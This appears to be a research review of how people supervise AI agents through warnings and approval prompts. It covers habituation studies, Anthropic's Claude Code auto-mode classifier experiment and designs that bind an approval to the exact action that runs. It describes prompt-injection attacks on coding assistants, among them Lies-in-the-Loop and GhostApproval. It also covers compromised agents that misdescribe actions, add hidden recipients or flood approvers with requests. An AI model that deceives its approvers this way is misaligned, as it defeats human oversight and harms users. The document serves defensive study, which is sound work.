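Interrupting people seems to help most when they can easily check what the agent has done. In the cover-letter task, where the hidden instruction caused an odd spelling, the share who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the one-time notice to 40% with the alert. In the web-search task it rose from 9.8% to 50%. The increases were much smaller in the travel task (7.9% to 15%) and the email task (9.3% to 15%), which took more work to check. These figures are rough because only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is about three people. Li and colleagues didn't vary the difficulty of checking within a task, so other differences between the tasks may have contributed. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify.

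A useful warning has to prompt a check and make it easy. If a school secretary paying a coach company sees only that the payment "may be risky", she has to work out what might be wrong, and she may just recheck the name and the sum. If the warning shows that the account number differs from the one the school used last year, and includes the company's phone number from the school's own records, she can find out in one call whether the new account number is correct.

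General warnings can change what people think of an assistant without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Labels warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong reduced trust slightly, but people were still about as convinced that they were right and no more willing to repair the conflict. The results don't rule out a small benefit. Flattery about a quarrel also differs from a false statement about a payment, which a person can check against a record.

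Warnings may make people doubt good advice as well as bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with AI advice. The trial tested a constant disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. HAT-Lab couldn't have detected this problem because it had no honest agents for people to doubt by mistake.

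Warnings can also reassure people. In HAT-Lab, participants who missed the attack often trusted AI systems more afterwards, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. That trust could be dangerous outside the laboratory, where software will miss some attacks. Real alerts will also include false alarms, which wear down people's attention, as approval prompts do.

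### What training can do

Li and colleagues suggest training people with simulated attacks, as pilots train in flight simulators. Among participants who noticed an attack after reminders or alerts, over 90% said they would be more careful in future. But they had just learned that the study contained attacks, and the researchers didn't test them again to see whether they were more careful. There is reason to doubt that they would be, because 76% of participants said before the tasks that they often or always checked AI output, and those who claimed to check often noticed no more attacks than the others did.

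Telling people what to watch for may not be enough either. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers knew that the researchers would assess the security of their code, but few considered security when they used the assistant, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI didn't reduce people's reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT.

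Feedback on a person's own mistakes looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers how their first three solutions had done halfway through the session. The programmers then fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%. They didn't check more often than before, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

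Any benefit may also fade quickly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a failure they could see, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. At work, though, most of an agent's output is correct, and the gaps between failures are much longer.

To find out whether training works, employers could give staff an unannounced test some weeks later, with a mix of honest and deceptive replies from the assistant. They would need to count both the deceptions that staff catch and the honest replies that they wrongly reject, because staff who have only learned to distrust everything would also do well at catching deceptions.

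## Why do people approve actions they should refuse?

People who work with a compromised agent usually have to notice a problem that nobody points out. An approval prompt should make this easier by drawing attention to one particular action, but people approve nearly all of these requests, including some they would refuse if they read them carefully. Security researchers found similar behaviour with phone permissions, security warnings and login requests long before agents existed.

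### Permissions on early Android phones

In 2011, before installing an app, an Android phone displayed a list of the app's permissions, such as reading the user's contacts or sending text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. Google didn't review the apps, so it relied on users to turn down apps that requested too much access.

To find out whether users look at an app's permissions before installing it, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones (*Android Permissions*, 2012). Without mentioning security, they asked each person in the second group to find a coupon app and describe what they were looking at. Of the 24 people they could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten didn't know it existed. The survey result was similar to the observed rate of about 17%, with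 17.5% saying they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app.

Many people who did look at the list of permissions would not have understood it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. The marking was strict, since people had to choose every correct option and no wrong ones. But even those who said they had read the permissions answered only 30% of the questions correctly, compared with 19% for the others.

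People pay less attention to approval prompts as they answer more of them. When the prompts come from AI agents, this is called approval fatigue. App permissions show a similar pattern. In one study, ten people knew about the list of permissions but ignored it, and three of them said they used to read it. About 90% of apps displayed such a list. One woman had worried about apps that wanted her location, but stopped worrying because so many apps asked for it.

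### How repetition weakens a warning

People respond less to something that keeps recurring, which psychologists call habituation. It happens quickly and without any decision to stop paying attention. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans in which activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time people saw a warning.

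In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and showed them 40 security warnings, each four times a day. Brain activity and eye movements indicated that attention fell as the warnings were repeated. It partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

The researchers also ran a three-week experiment with 102 students, because scans can't show whether people make worse decisions. Each weekday the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. They were told to reject any app with one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and had passed a quiz on them. They saw fewer than five permission screens a day on average. At the start they rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students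 who always saw the same screen design rejected 55%, while those who saw a changing design rejected 76%.

The students knew the rule, so ignorance doesn't explain the decline. They may have grown bored with the study or learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule, but neither explains why the changing design helped, because both groups had those experiences.

Vance and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that is closer to what an attacker needs. People saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession, and then its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

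### Login requests sent until someone accepts

Many employers protect accounts with a second step after the password, a request on the employee's phone to approve the login. A criminal who has stolen the password can trigger these requests repeatedly and hope the employee approves one.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires more than a password to log in. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* analyses 15,000 attacks between June 2023 and May 2024 in which criminals sent people login requests to approve. About 5% succeeded. Most people who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 or more. Wearing people down therefore seems to matter less than the method's usual name, "MFA fatigue", suggests. Timing may matter more. In the United States, the requests peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many employees were logging in anyway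 and could mistake the criminal's request for their own.

An attacker with many targets can succeed even if few people accept. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reported that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If an attacker had the passwords of 200 of these users and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 87%.

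Microsoft's main remedy was number matching. The login screen displays a two-digit number, and the user has to type it into the phone. Someone who hasn't started a login doesn't have the number. Weinert wrote that number matching and showing the login's app and location together eliminated these attacks for customers who turned both on. Microsoft later made number matching compulsory, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

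The same remedy would do little for agents, because an agent's prompt arrives during a task the person started, whereas an employee who receives a criminal's login request hasn't started a login. The school secretary paying the coach company would have had the number in front of her and typed it. She would have been more likely to stop the theft if the prompt had made her type the last digits of the company's account number from the school's own records.

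### A dangerous command shown to 1,053 testers

Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most users would start in auto mode, where a permission classifier (an automated check that allows or blocks an agent's action) replaces most of the prompts. It also described an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

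A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but the rate fell to about 5% among those who had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

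Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers would have had to answer every prompt to stop six more commands.

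A second check is most useful when it catches what the first misses, but the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Some of the commands may have looked harmless to both. But the testers had also been answering routine prompts all session, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with only a handful of doubtful commands.

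### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that by August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of prompts. The company says this suggests many people click without reading, but the rate alone can't prove it because most prompts are for harmless commands.

An approval rate doesn't show whether a programmer catches dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them dangerous. A careful programmer refuses both, along with 28 harmless ones the agent made because it misunderstood the task. A careless programmer refuses 30 harmless requests and approves both dangerous ones. Both programmers approve 97% of requests. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, as the researchers did in the experiment.

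Claude Code users also reject 39% of plans, in which Claude describes what it intends to do before starting, so they don't accept everything it proposes. A plan is probably easier to assess than a command, since it uses ordinary language and concerns what the user wants. But plans may deserve rejection more often. A user might reject a reasonable plan after thinking of a better one, while a simple command, such as one that lists the files in a folder, seldom has a better alternative.

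People's settings are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, because they allowed programs that can run any code. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

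These settings also affect the approval rate. Because the rate leaves out every action that ran without a prompt, it may understate how much people let through.

Turning off permission prompts can be sensible on an isolated computer with nothing valuable on it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% of 107 software practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission request in an isolated environment. But people also turn prompts off where there is something to lose. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, links 80 of them to automatic approval. People report incidents when something has gone wrong, so this count doesn't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

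### Would people do better on their own projects?

With 1,053 testers, the margin of sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The experiment's design creates much more uncertainty. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose, and they could reasonably assume that the research company had made the environment safe. This probably made them more willing to approve actions. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them less willing.

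The commands were also chosen for the study. Anthropic's article doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was, or whether the commands closely resembled those the classifier was built to block. A real attacker would try to choose a command that suited the task, and such a command might get past both people and the classifier more often.

Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary prompts the testers refused. HAT-Lab has a similar gap because every agent in it was deceptive. If the testers refused 3% of harmless requests, the same rate at which Claude Code's users refuse requests overall, the danger accounted for only about 11 of the 13.6 percentage points.

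The drop from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers decided when to show the command. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and fast clickers might have refused less often from the start.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the result, which it used to justify a change to its product. The announcement promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude working for longer, and says that business customers who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. The research company recorded the testers' decisions, but Anthropic commissioned the study and reported the results. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals don't lead to safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands,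 and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic has some evidence from real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

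An earlier test, in March, was less favourable to the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions that Anthropic's employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The employees had caught some of these, so careful review does happen. Anthropic wrote at the time that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

People also did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated agent as it handled things like email, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action refused about 60% of these excessive actions, letting through 96 of 238.

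The two refusal rates measure different things, since an action can exceed a request without being dangerous. Yan's participants also had advantages. They saw only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't requested. They had also just judged examples of the same kinds of action. Programmers at work see many more prompts and far fewer bad ones, so their refusal rate is probably closer to the one in Anthropic's experiment, but it could be well above 13.6%.

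### Habituation calls for fewer prompts

Habituation during the session explains only a small part of Anthropic's result. If all the testers had stayed as alert as they were early on, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may already have had the habit of approving, since anyone who had used such tools before would have answered many prompts.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of programmers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, though people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

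The obvious remedy is to prompt people only for actions that matter. Designers can also vary how the prompts look. In the app-store experiment, this variation reduced the drop in students' refusals from 32 percentage points to 11. But those students saw about 24 screens a week, while a programmer may get hundreds of prompts in a day, so the variations would soon become familiar too.

Asking people for approval less often isn't always enough. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. They answered about 11 prompts, compared with 18 in the group that approved every action individually. But about 60% of the actions that went beyond the request went ahead, compared with 40% in the other group. People had approved 133 of the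 148 that went ahead. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, in which case cutting them would bring little benefit. Setting the rules may also have made people feel protected, although the study didn't test this.

### Lack of expertise calls for plain language or another reviewer

A person may read every word of a permission prompt and still not know what the command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for permission, notes that technical users can judge a command from its raw text, but others typically can't. Asking a school secretary for approval less often, or showing her a brighter warning, wouldn't help her understand a shell command.

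The prompt could instead describe the consequence in everyday words, such as "this permanently deletes last year's invoices". If no short description is enough, the software could send the request to someone who can judge it, such as the school's computer technician. That takes longer and uses the technician's time, so it makes sense only for rare and serious actions.

General awareness of the risks doesn't seem to make programmers more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose software could cause physical,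 medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did.

The survey relies on people's own accounts and can't show that awareness causes carelessness. People who approve more without reading may run into more problems. But the results give employers little reason to expect that a talk about the dangers of agents would change how staff answer prompts.

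### Poor information calls for showing the effects

Even an expert can't judge what an approval prompt leaves out. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine to any programmer, but the script can contain any instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its 290 incident reports to prompts that showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

The remedy here is to show an action's effects, such as which files will change, what will leave the computer and who will receive it. Programmers already have a good way to do this for file edits, called a diff, which shows the old and new lines together. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to passwords or other sensitive files. These developers may have been more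 careful in general, but those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not reliably better at checking its actions. Of that group, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The habit of looking at a concrete change may therefore matter more than overall diligence.

Many approval prompts for commands still show only one line of text, and software can't always work out in advance what a program will do. The software could first run the program on a copy of the files and show the differences, but this wouldn't reveal the effects of any email or payment the program sends. Approval prompts also need to describe the action truthfully, which an attacker who controls the agent may be able to prevent.

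### Time pressure calls for making it cheaper to wait

A person who understands a request and has all the details may still approve it too quickly, because the agent does nothing until they answer. A better explanation of the command wouldn't address this. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that checking defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

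Designers can reduce the pressure to approve by letting the agent continue with other parts of the task while a request waits. The person could then review several requests together at a convenient time, provided the length of the list doesn't tempt them to approve everything. If the agent works on an easily restored copy of the files, many requests become unnecessary.

Employers create some of the pressure when they expect agents to save time but don't allow time for supervision. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, half of whom both said that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Employers who count only finished work also reward people for approving actions without reading them.

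The evidence on time pressure is mainly self-reported, and neither Anthropic nor Yan varied it experimentally. A researcher could do so by repeating Anthropic's experiment with one group paid by the hour and another paid by the task. If the hourly group refused many more of the dangerous commands, employers would have a reason to change their deadlines before redesigning the prompts.

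## How can an approval be tied to exactly the action that runs?

Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if the software then does what the prompt describes. It can fail to do so in three ways.

The approval prompt can misdescribe the action, as when an agent asks to email a report to one person but sends it to two. The software can also treat an approval as covering more than the prompt showed, such as further payments when the person agreed to only one. Or the action can change after the person approves it, so that a transfer of £20 goes out as £2,000.

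Researchers have found all three problems in released products, mostly in agents that write software. Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* describes how a stranger's text could make an agent present a harmful command as harmless. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports that a hostile project could make six coding assistants change a different file from the one the user expected. In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) found products that used a person's approval of one action to carry out another. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, one click to trust a project folder also let programs that came with the folder start.

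### Does clicking "approve" mean accepting the risk?

The companies that make these products disagree about whether such cases are security flaws. When Checkmarx reported Lies-in-the-Loop in August 2025, Anthropic replied that the attack was outside the company's threat model, the set of dangers a product is supposed to withstand. The attack worked only if the user approved the command, and Anthropic wrote that "users are responsible for carefully reviewing all permission prompts", including any part they had to scroll to see.

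Microsoft gave a similar answer about Copilot Chat, its assistant for programmers. Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* reproduces Microsoft's reply that the behaviour "does not meet our classification for a security vulnerability". Microsoft argued that the attack needed several unusual actions by the user, didn't work reliably and came with warnings. It also assumes that users review and trust the code they choose to run. But it passed the report to its engineers so they could look for ways to make the behaviour clearer. Microsoft had a fairly strong case, because Checkmarx itself found that the misleading text in Copilot Chat appeared only after the user had answered the prompt.

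The companies disagreed more clearly about GhostApproval. Anthropic again wrote, "This falls outside our current threat model", because the user had agreed to trust the folder and had then approved the change. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated it as a flaw and fixed it between May and June 2026. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged Wiz's report but hadn't announced a fix when Wiz published in July.

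Claude Code now warns users in this situation. Anthropic told Wiz that it released the warning on 5 February 2026 as a result of an internal review, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. However, Wiz lists a later version of Claude Code as affected, and its article doesn't resolve the contradiction.

There is a good practical argument for Anthropic's position. A coding agent has to be able to run commands, and no company could prevent every harm that can come to someone who opens a stranger's project and approves whatever it requests. Checkmarx disagreed but said it could see Anthropic's point of view, and called the company's explanations consistent and clear.

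Wiz counters that people can't consent to an action if they have the wrong information about it. One test is whether someone who read the whole prompt could have known what would happen. In Checkmarx's test of Claude Code, anyone who looked far enough through the prompt could have found the harmful command. The prompt still deceived every developer who tried it, though Checkmarx doesn't say how many there were. In GhostApproval, careful reading wouldn't have helped, because the prompt named the wrong file. Of the six assistants, Amazon's and Windsurf's changed the file before asking for approval, and Augment's didn't ask at all.

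Folder-trust prompts vary in the same way. Adversa AI compared four coding agents and found that the prompt in Google's Gemini CLI listed the programs that would start, while Cursor's gave a general warning about them. The prompts in Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI asked only whether the user trusted the folder. An earlier version of Claude Code had mentioned the programs and let users trust the folder without starting them. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic regards "Yes, I trust this folder" as consent to everything in the project's configuration. Adversa AI doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to define consent this way, but objects that the prompt doesn't tell users what they are agreeing to.

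The argument about responsibility therefore depends on the quality of the prompt. A user of Gemini CLI who sees the list and presses "trust" has accepted much more of the risk than one who sees only a general question. But people approve nearly all the prompts they see, so a company that relies on their judgement can expect some of these attacks to succeed, whoever is at fault.

### Answers given in the agent's own chat

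*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets out two conditions that an approval must meet to protect the user. An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and it must be valid only for the exact action that runs.

A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails both conditions. The agent writes the question, and anyone who can post in the chat can answer it. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers attacked working agents. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

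Sending the approval prompt to the owner's phone makes it much harder for someone else to answer. But if the agent still writes its text, the owner may be approving a false description. Similarly, a one-time code shows that someone has the owner's phone but doesn't identify an action, so a compromised agent can ask for a code for one action and use it for another.

### Codes that work for only one payment

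European payment rules from 2018 already require "dynamic linking", which means the code that authorises a remote payment must be tied to a particular amount and payee. The payer has to see both, and the code stops working if either changes. If the school secretary receives a code for £400 to the coach company, a thief who steals it can't use it to send £4,000 or to pay somebody else.

Effect binding extends this idea to any action an agent can take. It makes an approval valid only for the exact action shown, so the approval can't cover anything more and the action can't change afterwards. But it can't protect someone who approved the wrong action because the prompt was false.

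The digital-signature principle "what you see is what you sign" deals with false prompts. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes how it is applied in hardware wallets, which are devices that hold cryptocurrency keys. The wallet shows each transaction on its own screen, so malware on the owner's computer can't change what the owner reads. The equivalent for agents is trusted rendering, in which code the agent can't influence builds the approval prompt from the actual action.

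Weng points out that this is harder for agents than for wallets. A payment consists of a few facts that most people understand, but an agent's action may be a long command that has to be translated into plain language first. The agent would normally do the translating, but an attacker may control it.

### Agent Step-Up from request to action

Kodathala and colleagues combined effect binding and trusted rendering in a design called Agent Step-Up. They built it mainly as a standard to test other designs against, and they acknowledge that most of its parts had been published before. It relies on a gateway, a program that runs on a separate computer and holds the passwords and keys needed to act. The agent can send an email or make a payment only by asking the gateway.

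The process starts when the agent sends the gateway a request, *q*, that names a tool, its arguments (such as the recipient and the text of an email) and the session it belongs to. The gateway normalises the request, which means rewriting it in a standard form. It puts email addresses in lower case, replaces shortcuts to files with the files' real locations, and refuses any argument it doesn't recognise. An attacker can otherwise write one action in several ways and hope that a check misses one of them. The result is the effect descriptor, Δ:

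Δ = Canon(*q*)

Canon stands for the normalising step. The agent may also send an explanation of what it is doing, but this never becomes part of Δ.

The gateway's policy then allows the action, refuses it or requires approval. If approval is required, the gateway stores the descriptor and computes its digest, *h*, which works like a fingerprint:

*h* = H(JCS(Δ))

The gateway writes the descriptor in a fixed format and calculates a short number, the digest, from the result. JCS is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a set of rules for writing structured data so that the same content always produces the same characters. H is SHA-256, a standard function that turns data of any length into a 256-bit number. The same descriptor therefore always has the same digest. Changing even one character of the recipient's address changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two descriptors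 with the same digest.

Next, the gateway builds the approval prompt from the descriptor and sends it to the user's phone without passing it through the agent. The title lists every recipient, account and file that the action affects. The prompt also marks new recipients, makes hidden characters visible, and shows where it has shortened a long passage. The agent's explanation goes in a closed box with a label warning that it may be false.

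To approve, the user unlocks a passkey, a digital key stored on the phone. The phone signs a value that combines the digest *h* with an identifier for this request and a random number. The signature therefore can't authorise a different action, and the gateway accepts it only once. Anyone with the matching public key can later check that the user's phone signed that digest.

Finally, the gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used, and carries out the descriptor it stored at the start, which the agent has had no chance to replace. If the agent sends the request again with different arguments, the new digest doesn't match *h*, and the gateway rejects the request.

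Users can also tick "allow similar" to avoid repeated prompts. This could again make approvals too broad, so the gateway writes the limits itself and includes them in what the phone signs. The amount can vary up to a maximum, and a message's wording can vary up to a certain length, but recipients, accounts and files must stay the same. The permission expires and works only a set number of times.

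### An email with a second recipient

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker who controls the agent makes it add a hidden copy to another address. The agent's own description of the email names the file, the boss and the subject line correctly, but leaves out the copy. Because the description matches the original request, the user can't detect the copy by comparing the two.

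The gateway builds its prompt from the request the agent submitted, which contains both addresses. Both appear in the title, with a note underneath that there are two recipients. The agent's incomplete description appears only in the box for untrusted text.

Kodathala and colleagues gave both versions to 15 language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the trusted prompt. One model explained its approval by writing, "The action matches the user's request exactly". When it saw the trusted prompt, the same model objected to the recipient, whom the user had never mentioned.

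The digest would stop a different version of the attack. If the user had approved an email to the boss alone and the agent had then added the second address, the new descriptor would have had a different digest, and the gateway would have refused to send the email.

### How well it worked without any people

The evaluation of Agent Step-Up used language models or simple programs in place of human approvers, with error rates that the researchers assumed. The results can show whether a design gives the approver the right information, but not how often people would use that information.

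Effect binding was the most reliable part. When approvals applied to a whole session instead of one action, changing the action after approval and using an approval twice both succeeded in every trial. Agent Step-Up stopped both attacks every time. The researchers also proved these properties with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols. The proof that only an action the person approved will run assumes that the person decides from the trusted part of the prompt, that an attacker can't register a passkey in the person's name, and that the page on the phone shows the same action that the phone signs. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

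The test of trusted rendering used 609 pairs of a user's task and an attack, taken from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for prompt injection. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the attacker's action. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with two simulated approvers.

| Simulated approver | Agent's own description | Trusted prompt with the agent's explanation | Trusted prompt alone |
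|---|---|---|---|
| Compares everything shown with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's explanation when there is one | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The fall from 54% to 3% is the paper's main result, but it depends on an approver that never overlooks anything, which the researchers say is better than any person. The remaining 3% were actions that the policy allowed without approval. The second row shows that a truthful prompt makes no difference to someone who reads only the agent's explanation. Leaving out the explanation would be safer for such people, though some might find it harder to understand why the agent is asking.

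The 15 language models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly unusual. They caught 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's descriptions and 98% when shown the trusted prompts. Every model improved, and removing the agent's explanation barely changed their decisions. The models evidently used the trusted part of the prompt when they had it, but people might not.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the trusted prompt, compared with none when they saw the agent's description. The test used placeholder text instead of real content in messages and files, and only the trusted prompt displayed it. The models gave this text as their reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. Still, a prompt that shows more detail gives the approver more to object to, and some of those objections will be mistaken.

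Showing only the amount and payee, as the payment rules require, was less effective for agents in general than showing the full prompt. With a simulated approver that sometimes missed details and an agent that described its actions honestly, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the shorter prompt and 6% with the full one. The shorter prompt doesn't show an email's text or an extra recipient, either of which can do harm.

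The effect of "Allow similar" depended on the approver. In one attack, the agent tried to send an email to a new recipient under an existing permission. With the approver that sometimes missed details, the attack succeeded 20% of the time without the feature and never with it. With an approver that approved 30% of prompts without reading them, the feature raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because each careless approval also covered later actions.

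An agent can also send one request after another until somebody approves. Without limits, this always succeeded against the simulated approver. Agent Step-Up allows only one waiting request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, because any of the remaining attempts can succeed. The rate depends on how often the simulated approver is assumed to make mistakes.

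The phone added no measurable protection. A trusted prompt on the agent's own computer did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because that version lacked "allow similar". The similar results were almost inevitable, since none of the attacks tampered with the computer's screen. A phone should help if an attacker has taken over the whole computer, but the experiments didn't test that.

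The phone's signature also creates a record, so someone investigating the coach payment could use the signed digest and the stored descriptor to establish exactly which payment the secretary's phone had approved. The signature can't prove what she saw, because the phone signs the digest without displaying it and relies on the gateway's page to show the matching prompt.

### What agent software does now

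Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes, the software that developers use to run agents and connect them to tools. They tested nine and reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw, without running it. One of the nine, smolagents, had no approval step to test.

They could measure effect binding in eight runtimes. Three ran only the approved action: OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen, and the Python software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Google's ADK refused altered requests, but someone who could edit its stored sessions could still change the action. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, the action could be changed after approval, though the problem in CrewAI was minor.

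The researchers could measure flooding in seven runtimes, none of which limited the number of approval requests. In five of them, a single model turn produced 20 requests. The researchers also concluded from the documentation that no runtime kept a signed record of approvals that an outsider could check.

These results describe what developers get by default. A careful team can add its own checks, and a company can restrict who can edit a waiting action. The audit also left out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor because their code is proprietary, so it provides little evidence about products that many programmers use.

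Kumar's tests support the finding that the action that runs can differ from the one that was approved. In seven releases of Agno, a user who wasn't allowed to approve a transfer could change it after an administrator had approved it. Kodathala and colleagues found the same problem in the newest release they tried. Kumar also reproduced it in 12 versions of LangGraph's server, but only in a setup that let one user edit an action while another was deciding whether to approve it. Forbidding such edits solved the problem. OpenAI's software rejected every altered action, which shows that a runtime can pause for approval and resume later without this weakness.

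An approval that nobody can forge can still be used for the wrong action. *Approval Laundering* (2026) tested a cryptographically protected approval token on 118 recorded runs of a coding agent. The token stopped approvals from being misused through delegation and, in the one situation tested, from being used in the wrong session. But it did not stop actions whose arguments or scope differed from what the person had approved. Agent Step-Up avoids this by including every argument in the digest.

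In the protocols that Kodathala and colleagues attacked, problems with what the user was shown were more common than problems with tying the approval to the action. Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected every attempt to alter a payment, but its sample prompt identified payees by a name that the merchant chooses, so two different payees could look the same. Microsoft's design for approving agents' actions also detected altered actions. MCP's form for asking the user a question passed on whatever text the connected tool supplied. In one test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical prompts, and both went through after the user accepted. MCP's specification already recommends a different method for sensitive requests.

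### Consent Integrity for commands

Two other designs deal with working out what an action means, the step that Agent Step-Up handles least thoroughly. Agent Step-Up's descriptor records a command and its arguments, but the list of recorded details doesn't include the contents of a script the command runs.

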